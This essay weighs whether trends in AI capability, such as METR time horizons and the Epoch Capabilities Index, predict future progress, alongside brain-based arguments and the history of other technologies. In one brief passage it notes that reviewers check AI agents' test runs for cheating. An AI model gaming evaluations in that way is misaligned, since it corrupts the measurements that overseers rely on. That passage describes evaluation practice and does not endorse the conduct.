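# Is past progress in AI a reliable guide to future progress? The evidence of trends and of the brain

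## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the late 2010s, and many measures of it have risen along fairly regular curves. Researchers, economists and forecasters disagree about what this record implies for the next five or twenty years. They also disagree about what can be inferred from the human brain, which has general intelligence and acquires it from far less data than current AI systems use.

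*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is a recent example of extrapolating a trend. It extends the trend in a chart from the AI company Anthropic, which tracks how much of the company's research work AI has automated, and projects a "superhuman AI researcher" in late 2027. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. A different series, based on staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, gives mid-2028.

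Sceptics answer that growth curves flatten. A 2026 conference paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, makes this case about the best-known AI trend, the evaluation organisation METR's measurements of the length of task that AI models can complete. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and finds that growth has already stopped accelerating. It claims only that the exponential forecasts are fragile, and offers no rigorous forecast of its own. Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, grants that nothing grows for ever but adds that the flattening need not begin now.

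Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, argues from the brain instead. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he doubted that scaling present methods up a hundredfold would transform everything, and said that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people do. Yet he took human learning as grounds for confidence, calling it "a proof that it can be done". He added that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case the machine version might be harder to build.

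### Possibility, headroom and pace

Sutskever's position is hard to place between optimists and sceptics because the dispute mixes several questions. One is whether human-level machine intelligence, meaning a system that can do the range of intellectual work people do, is possible at all. Others are how far the efficiency of AI systems could improve and how fast it will.

A working example can show that human-level AI is possible, whereas a rising curve leaves open a ceiling just short of human ability. The existence argument takes the human brain as that example and concludes that general intelligence can be built. It assumes that an artefact could do whatever the brain does to produce intelligence, which some philosophers deny. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) trace this denial to John Searle and Colin McGinn, whom they present as holding that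 intelligence may depend on features peculiar to biology. Anyone who holds that view will learn nothing about machines from how much energy or data the brain uses.

Headroom is the distance between present efficiency and the best attainable. The useful evidence about it is how much energy, arithmetic and experience a brain and a machine each need for a task, and what limits physical law sets for both. This evidence does not show when progress will happen.

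The pace of AI progress depends on money, chips and research effort, and on how hard each further improvement is to find. The past record is evidence about that pace, and forecasters can test their interpretations of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the history of four capability measures and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Knowing the mechanism behind a trend helps more than fitting any curve to it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people are susceptible can say roughly when cases will level off. AI forecasters, as Alexander observes, know what data centres cost but do not know why larger models keep getting better or how long researchers will keep finding new methods.

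In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the possibility of superintelligence from the pace of technological progress. He argued that the arrival of what he called posthumanity depends on two conditions, that technological trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible. Neither condition implies the other, so a sceptic who says that growth will slow by 2030 and an optimist who says that the brain learns from a tiny fraction of the data that AI systems use may both be right.

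Fisher and Severini divide the debate similarly, into the possibility of non-biological intelligence, the proper time frame for predictions and the long-run trajectory of technology. They conclude that no scientific proof is available on any of the three. That seems right for claims about the whole history of technology, but it is too pessimistic for shorter-range forecasts, which people can score once the predicted dates have passed.

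### Two ways of forecasting

Ege Erdil, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter in March 2025, distinguished two methods of forecasting AI progress. Trend extrapolation projects future progress from what AI systems have done and how fast they have changed. The alternative starts from how much computation and data a task needs, and how hard it is to tell the system whether it has succeeded. The brain is evidence for this second method because its resource use indicates what is enough for any mental task that people perform.

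Past trends and comparisons with the brain can give very different dates for human-level AI. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recounts that the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts in 2012 how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Extending their answers gave a wait of a century or longer. In 1999, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations per second, combined this with the steady growth of chip performance known as Moore's law, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. Neither date has arrived, so nobody can yet judge which forecast is more accurate.

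Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but much the worse one for tasks that AI cannot do at all. His main example is a table that Andrew Ng, a former leader of the Google Brain team who was then running AI at the Chinese company Baidu, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in November 2016. In the article, *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) wrote that almost all recent progress was of one type, in which software takes an input A and quickly produces a simple response B. For example, it takes a photograph and reports whether there are people in it. Ng's rule of thumb was that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes an ordinary person under a second. His table does not include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming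 or mathematics, which were the abilities that stood out by 2025.

Ng was telling executives what the technology could do for them at the time. He didn't fit a curve, and he allowed that a breakthrough might come. His table is a good example of why a list of present abilities is a poor guide to future ones, but it doesn't show whether a measured trend will continue on a task that systems already perform to some degree.

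Erdil finds the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 calculation of what AI would add to economic output over ten years. In the calculation, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages. Automation would pay for itself in perhaps 23% of those, a share taken from research on computer vision, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Labour is half the cost of such a task, so saving 30% on labour cuts the total cost by 15% and raises productivity by 17.6% (1/0.85 ≈ 1.176). Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's own 0.7%. Erdil accepts this as a forecast for slightly better language models, but he objects to the 20% figure because using it means assuming that AI will be able to do the same tasks in 2034 as in 2024.

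Extrapolation also requires choosing which past period to extend. In early 2025, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, could not tell whether the previous year's faster growth would continue or return to its earlier rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. He reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the faster trend continued and several of his forecasts were too low.

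Even a correctly extended trend line needs interpreting. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, concedes that a steady line often holds for another year or two, but argues that nobody knows which height on the graph corresponds to which ability. A forecaster might predict exactly how well a future model will guess the next word in a text and still have no idea how well it will play chess. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam makes the related argument that standard tests favour clear-cut tasks, and that AI does far worse on the messy work inside AI companies than the test curves suggest.

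Reasoning from resources also has a gap. A developer with as much computing power and data as a brain uses would still need a learning procedure as good as the brain's, and no one can measure how long the search for one will take. Erdil spreads his probability evenly over a very wide range of search efforts. This is candid about the uncertainty, but the date he arrives at depends heavily on the range he chose.

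### Training a language model

Most of the curves in dispute describe language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI programming tools. A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict how a stretch of text continues. Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks (Frank 2023). In the first phase, pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It does this over trillions of tokens. In the second phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as a maths problem or a piece of code, a checker marks the result, and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This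 phase yields much less information per token processed. In pre-training every token provides a correction, but an attempt at a long task can run past a million tokens and produce only a single verdict of success or failure. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts this at less than one bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer, per million tokens generated.

### Computation, data and the shape of a curve

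Researchers count this work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point, such as 2.5 × 3.1, and FLOP/s is the number of steps per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, performs 10^25 FLOP. A person's lifetime learning can be estimated the same way. Erdil takes the brain to perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion (10^9) seconds, which gives about 10^24 FLOP.

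The cluster's total is ten times the person's, a difference of one order of magnitude. Erdil's figure for the brain is likewise one order of magnitude below Kurzweil's. Under steady exponential growth, a difference of this size shifts a forecast only modestly. If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or under seven years.

Better methods can stand in for more computation. Suppose that reaching a certain test score took 10^24 FLOP in 2024 and that an improved method reaches it with 10^23 in 2026. Algorithmic efficiency, which tracks how little training compute a method needs for a given level of performance, has then risen tenfold. Effective compute combines the two sources of progress:

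effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

A developer who spends 10^25 FLOP in 2026 with the improved method has 10^26 FLOP of effective compute in 2024 terms. The formula is accurate only if a gain measured at one scale also holds at a larger one, which is not guaranteed.

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer examples or less practice to reach a given skill, regardless of how much computation it does. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* notes that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo, whose driverless cars have logged millions of hours, was still working up to motorways and snow. The comparison somewhat overstates the teenager's efficiency, because the teenager has already had some sixteen years' practice at seeing and moving. Patel estimated in June 2026 that a person encounters about 200 million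 tokens of text by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model.

Headroom is also usually measured in orders of magnitude, and it is easily turned into a claim about pace. The essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that if the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the practical physical limit of energy efficiency, then hardware should improve by about six more orders of magnitude after matching the brain, which would take perhaps two decades at current rates. Six orders of magnitude is about 20 doublings, so the estimate of two decades assumes one doubling a year, a rate that can't be derived from the physical limit.

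A sigmoid is a curve that looks exponential at first and then flattens. Its simplest form is

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and t₀ is the inflection point, at which the curve has reached half of L and stops accelerating. Long before t₀ the formula is almost identical to L·e^(k(t − t₀)), a plain exponential. The total number of cases in an epidemic, Astral Codex Ten's example, follows roughly this path. Say the early counts run 10, 20, 40. They fit a town of 10,000 and a city of a million about equally well, because a higher ceiling with a later inflection point produces the same early numbers. The epidemiologist escapes the problem by looking up the population.

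Even someone experienced at fitting curves can go wrong without such outside knowledge. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted a sigmoid to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini point out that the American figure is now near 92%.

For AI, there is no population figure to look up for L. If the existence argument holds, the brain sets a minimum for L when L means the most that any machine could ever do. A curve fitted to past results estimates a different L, the ceiling on what the methods, budgets and data behind those results can achieve. That ceiling could be below human level or far above it.

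## How AI trends are measured and extended into the future

Extending a trend requires a quantity that can keep rising. Most AI tests are scored in per cent, so their scores cannot go above 100. METR's time horizon avoids this limit by measuring ability as a length of human working time, and it has become the best-known curve in the field.

### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR first measures how long people take. According to its running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful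 times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) The AI model, with tools for running code, then attempts each task six times, independently. Software marks the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of completing it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

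where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Take a model with a two-hour horizon and β = 1. Its chance on an eight-hour task is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and on a half-hour task it is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. Half an hour is therefore its 80% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is more like a new hire or a freelancer than someone who already knows the project.

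Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, thinks the 50% threshold is too lenient. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he writes that success half the time has nothing to do with reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. It has no 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

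The human times have also been criticized. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers on unrealistic tasks. This matters more for the level of the time horizons than for their growth rate. If the contractors were slow by a factor of two on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that differed between short and long tasks would distort the trend, however, and METR's data are weakest for long tasks. It has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its suite, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

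### From minutes to the edge of the scale

The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current chart differs slightly from these January figures. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report in The Decoder.

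| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
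| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so a lucky run on one or two of them can move the estimate by many hours. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), weeks after the enlarged suite came out, METR already considered the suite "nearly saturated". Since May, its chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

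METR has since built a harder suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. According to the rest of its title, these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, while models' performance on work that calls for judgement lags behind their coding.

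### One record, several growth rates

METR's estimate of the rate of progress depends on the starting year. METR calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024, equivalent to growth of about 3.6, 7 and 17 times a year.

Over two years, the choice of rate changes the projection more than twentyfold. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. By November 2027, the slowest rate gives a horizon of about 70 hours (a little under two working weeks), the middle rate about 255 hours (six weeks), and the fastest about 1,600 hours (most of a working year). An online commentary, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts growth at tenfold a year (a doubling every 110 days) but expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

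The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR moved from its old suite to the new one, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed. Its staff think the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

METR's formula also relies on a questionable assumption, that difficulty for a machine rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so a small improvement moves a model a long way up METR's chart.

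Models crossed most of this easy stretch in 2024, so part of the fast growth measured from that year may come from the scale. But the scale can't explain all of the growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch at 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or about one every 113 days, on the part of the scale where Fithian finds that progress is hard.

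### Saturated tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A test saturates when the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so it can no longer measure improvement. Think Fast, a suite of 37 benchmarks that measure how well a model answers without writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT), is approaching saturation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The usual curve then fitted the scores badly, and the researchers had to add ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks to get even a rough estimate of the model's time horizon.

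The research organisation Epoch AI deals with saturation by linking many tests together. Suppose that models A and B have both taken an easy test, and that B and C have both taken a hard one. B's two results show how much harder the second test is, which makes it possible to compare A with C. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this across dozens of benchmarks with the formula

score = σ(a × (C − D))

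where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is the standard sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1. A statistical fit finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150 points. The zero is arbitrary, so it would be meaningless to call GPT-5 15% more capable.

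The ECI closely tracks METR's time horizons. According to Naam, the 80% time horizon has doubled with each rise of about five ECI points, so linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. In September 2026, Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167, 17 points above GPT-5. By this rule of thumb, that is 3.4 doublings, or a horizon roughly ten times as long, in 13 months.

Whether the trend has recently steepened depends partly on which models a forecaster can see. Using Anthropic's own version of the index, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could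 also be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models rule this out. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the case. Anthropic's trend also isn't the whole field's, and Naam attributes much of the company's acceleration to catching up with competitors that had been ahead.

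### The S-curve that failed

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a position paper that first appeared as a preprint in February 2026, fitted a sigmoid to METR's data for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fitted curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025.

That date implies a ceiling, because a sigmoid's inflection point lies halfway up. METR's figures at the time were 94 minutes for o3, the leading model before that date, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, the leading model after it. Half the ceiling was therefore about 100 minutes, and the curve would level off a little above three hours.

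METR had already measured a model above that level. It added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, at 289 minutes on the old suite, but the preprint's list of models ends just before it. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within days of the preprint. Its estimate is about 12 hours, and even the lower end of the wide interval is five hours. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, gives the paper first place in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The runners-up are official forecasts that repeatedly predicted that solar power would level off and that falling birth rates would stabilize.

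Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but they measured error in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the minutes. Predicting 8 minutes for a model whose true horizon is 4 adds only 16 to the squared error. Predicting 180 minutes for a model whose true horizon is 170 adds 100, although the prediction is proportionally much closer. The sigmoid fitted so well because a fit in minutes depends mostly on the latest few models, which happened to lie close to a straight line. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

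They also tried a more elaborate exponential model, which includes METR's simple exponential as a special case. Its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of the simple model. The elaborate model could not have done worse if they had fitted both by the same criterion, so the result shows how much the method of fitting matters.

Their more interesting model multiplies together the contributions of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve. They prove that if several curves have evenly spaced inflection points, the product rises roughly exponentially until the last curve flattens. In the fitted version, basic language-model ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the ability to reason in writing before answering was due to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Only results from the second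 half of 2026 can test it, and METR's November findings that growth on some tasks was still exponential count against it.

The failure therefore rules out only the ceiling at about three hours. The time horizons fit many ceilings about equally well, which is one of METR's reasons for not fitting an S-curve, and they can't rule out a ceiling at, say, 100 hours. The exponential with a seven-month doubling time also predicted poorly. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, it would have predicted a little over three hours for the best model of February 2026, about a quarter of what METR measured. The results are also consistent with the preprint's claim that growth depends on a supply of new breakthroughs, because growth would be expected to continue while the supply lasts.

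### A rule for trends of unknown cause

If the data can't show where a trend will level off, a forecaster might consider how long trends usually last. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, recommends Lindy's Law for a process that nobody understands. Under this rule, the process will probably continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, seven years before he was writing, and estimates a 22% chance that the trend will end within another two years.

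The figure follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Let the trend have lasted T years so far and let L be its unknown total length. On this assumption the fraction already over, T/L, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next t years if L is less than T + t, which means that T/L is greater than T/(T + t). The probability of this is

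1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

With T = 7 and t = 2, the result is 2/9, or 22%. The trend has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years, but the average continuation is infinite because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long ones.

The answer depends heavily on the start date. It could equally be 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the current boom, or 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared and METR's fastest trend begins.

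| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of ending within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 12.5% | 26% |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 42% |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% | 71% |

Alexander's wording arguably favours the last row. He says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which on METR's figures was around 2024. But that change was an acceleration. The rule gives the chance of a change in either direction, so 50% would be too high an estimate of the chance of a slowdown.

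The assumption of a random moment is doubtful as well, because people start debating a trend once it has become conspicuous, and perhaps especially when they suspect that it is about to break. Forecasters also know things about AI that the rule ignores, such as which data centres companies are already building. Alexander offers the rule only as a default for people who distrust more detailed models, and admits that he does not know what the underlying distribution would mean in the case of AI. Even as a default, the 22% figure is hardly an estimate, because an equally reasonable start date more than doubles it.

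### How well technology trends have predicted the future

Other technologies have much longer records, which researchers can use to test extrapolation directly. In a method called hindcasting, they fit a curve using only the data available by some past year, then compare its predictions with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for predicting technology costs, using data on the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies. Wright's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles, performed best. A generalised Moore's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well, because production tends to grow exponentially. Each forecast's error was the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs. The square root of this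 error grew linearly with the length of the forecast, at about 2.5% a year.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained why errors grow. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. A forecaster who estimates the constant from m yearly changes and predicts τ years ahead should expect a squared error proportional to

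τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulation of shocks, and the second from misjudging the average rate, a mistake whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. Hindcasts on 53 technologies agreed well with the formula once it allowed for some correlation between the shocks of neighbouring years.

METR's trend, for example, had seven years of data in 2026. For m = 7, the expression equals about 2.6 at two years, 14 at seven years and 42 at fourteen. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these values, so compared with the error at two years, it is 2.3 times as large at seven years and four times as large at fourteen. On this evidence, extending a seven-year trend by two years is reasonable, but extending it by fourteen is mostly a guess about the average rate.

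AI may well be less predictable than the formula implies. Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies without a clear record of improvement, so their sample leaves out many that stalled early. They also assume a constant underlying rate of improvement, whereas the rate METR measured seems to have changed around 2024. And price per unit is a more stable measure than performance on a set of tasks that evaluators have to replace every year or so.

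### How AI forecasters have scored

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's benchmark results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and for "superforecasters", people who had predicted very accurately in earlier contests. The institute scored the short-range questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and the AI specialists 8.6%.

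Professional forecasters have also underestimated progress. The January 2026 forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* put the longest METR horizon at 24 hours at the end of the year, with 15 to 40 hours as the middle range. That was above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat under 20 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Think Fast was further off. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that the horizon for answers without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026.

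The best-known forecast on the other side is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very rapidly during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By that measure they had overestimated the speed of progress, though they were much less wrong than the superforecasters had been about the Olympiad.

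METR's assessment of Anthropic shifted opinion again in November 2026. thezvi calculates that AI's speedup of research is now several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, wrote that the "intelligence explosion" (a rapid feedback loop of AI improving AI) seems to be coming in 2027 "after all", in a comment quoted by Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that the original scenario overstates the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete inside AI companies by a factor of more than 100.

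Assessments of past AI forecasts differ widely because they measure different things. Forecasts of test scores have usually been too low, while the boldest forecasts of what AI would do in practice look too high or cannot yet be judged. Few forecasts have been scored, and many of those concern the same few years of unusually fast progress, so one surprise can make several of them wrong at once.

### What a height on the graph stands for

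The gap between tests and practice supports the objection that nobody knows which real abilities correspond to a given height on the chart. Naam compares time horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures that Google and OpenAI have published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, AI agents complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. The inferred horizons are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

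A constant gap would do little harm to a forecast, because at one doubling every four months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because reliability on real work has improved much more slowly than the benchmarks. As a partial check on this claim, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

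METR's formula can convert these percentages into rough horizons if we treat 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints) as the typical task lengths. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 130 in October, doubling every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's chart. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are uncertain because each month's curve is based on only two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the range that OpenAI reported. Still, the calculation suggests how both sides could be right about the same data. The agents have become much more likely to succeed at longer work, but only slightly more dependable on short work. Marcus's complaint about the 50% threshold therefore has more force for real tasks than for METR's, where the 50% and 80% horizons have risen together.

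A single time horizon also averages over very different kinds of work. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR's newer tests include work that is not marked automatically. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge, and according to Newsroom America the researchers considered none of them useful.

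## What makes technological trends stop, and what could stop this one

Past measurements of AI progress fit many different ceilings, so a forecaster looking for the real one has to start with what could cause progress to stop. Other technologies have stalled because a design reached a physical limit, an input ran out, each improvement took more research than the last, or the people paying for progress changed their minds. Each of these might have a counterpart in AI, and for some there is enough data to estimate when it could stop progress.

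### A design reaches its physical ceiling

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), clock speeds rose about a hundredfold per decade until around 2004, after which the industry's plans showed only a doubling per decade. In 2002 some forecasters still expected 30-gigahertz processors by 2010 (Semiconductor Engineering, *A Decade at the Ceiling*, 2014). Intel introduced a 3.8-gigahertz processor in 2004, and its fastest new model ten years later ran at 4.0 gigahertz.

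The trend had depended on a convenient property of transistors that the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974. Suppose that engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by a factor κ, typically 1.4. Each switch then uses 1/κ³ as much energy, the transistor can switch κ times as often, and κ² times as many transistors fit into the same area. The heat produced per unit of area changes by a factor of

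(1/κ³) × κ × κ² = 1

Each generation of chips was therefore faster and denser but ran no hotter.

This worked only while the voltage kept falling. A transistor that is off blocks current with an energy barrier, but the random motion of heat still carries some electrons over it. The National Research Council explains that lowering the barrier by a tenth of a volt increases this leakage about tenfold. The leakage was negligible when barriers were 0.8 volts, but by the early 2000s it was using a noticeable share of a chip's power, so engineers almost stopped reducing the voltage. At a fixed voltage, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ, so the heat per unit of area rises by a factor of κ², or roughly doubles, with every generation. The hottest chips were already close to 130 watts, the most that air cooling can remove.

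Designers had also been making chips faster by letting them use more power. Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its i486 would have been in the same manufacturing technology, but it used 23 times as much power. Anyone who had plotted power alongside speed would have seen that the exponential growth in speed depended on exponential growth in power, which was heading for a known limit.

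Computing as a whole kept improving. Intel's 2004 processor had about 125 million transistors, and its 2014 one had about 1.4 billion. After the earlier trend failed, manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip and run them in parallel. In its 2011 report, the National Research Council committee worried that nobody had found a good general way to program such chips. Parallel hardware turned out to suit neural networks very well, because training them consists mostly of multiplications that many processors can do at once, and the AI boom now runs on it.

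The airspeed record kept rising through several changes of design and then stopped. Piston engines took the official record to 469 mph in 1939. Jets took it to 606 mph in 1945, and a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, took it to 1,132 mph in 1956. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* calculates that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year before that flight and 129 mph a year from then until 1965. A forecaster extrapolating in 1955 would have predicted speeds that were far too low, while one who extended the newer rate from 1965 would have expected nearly 10,000 mph by 2026. The record is still the 2,193 mph that an SR-71 spy plane reached in 1976.

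Faster flight was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber in midair, reached 4,520 mph in 1967. But no later engine made such speeds practical for a crewed aircraft taking off from a runway, and few customers were willing to pay for such an aircraft.

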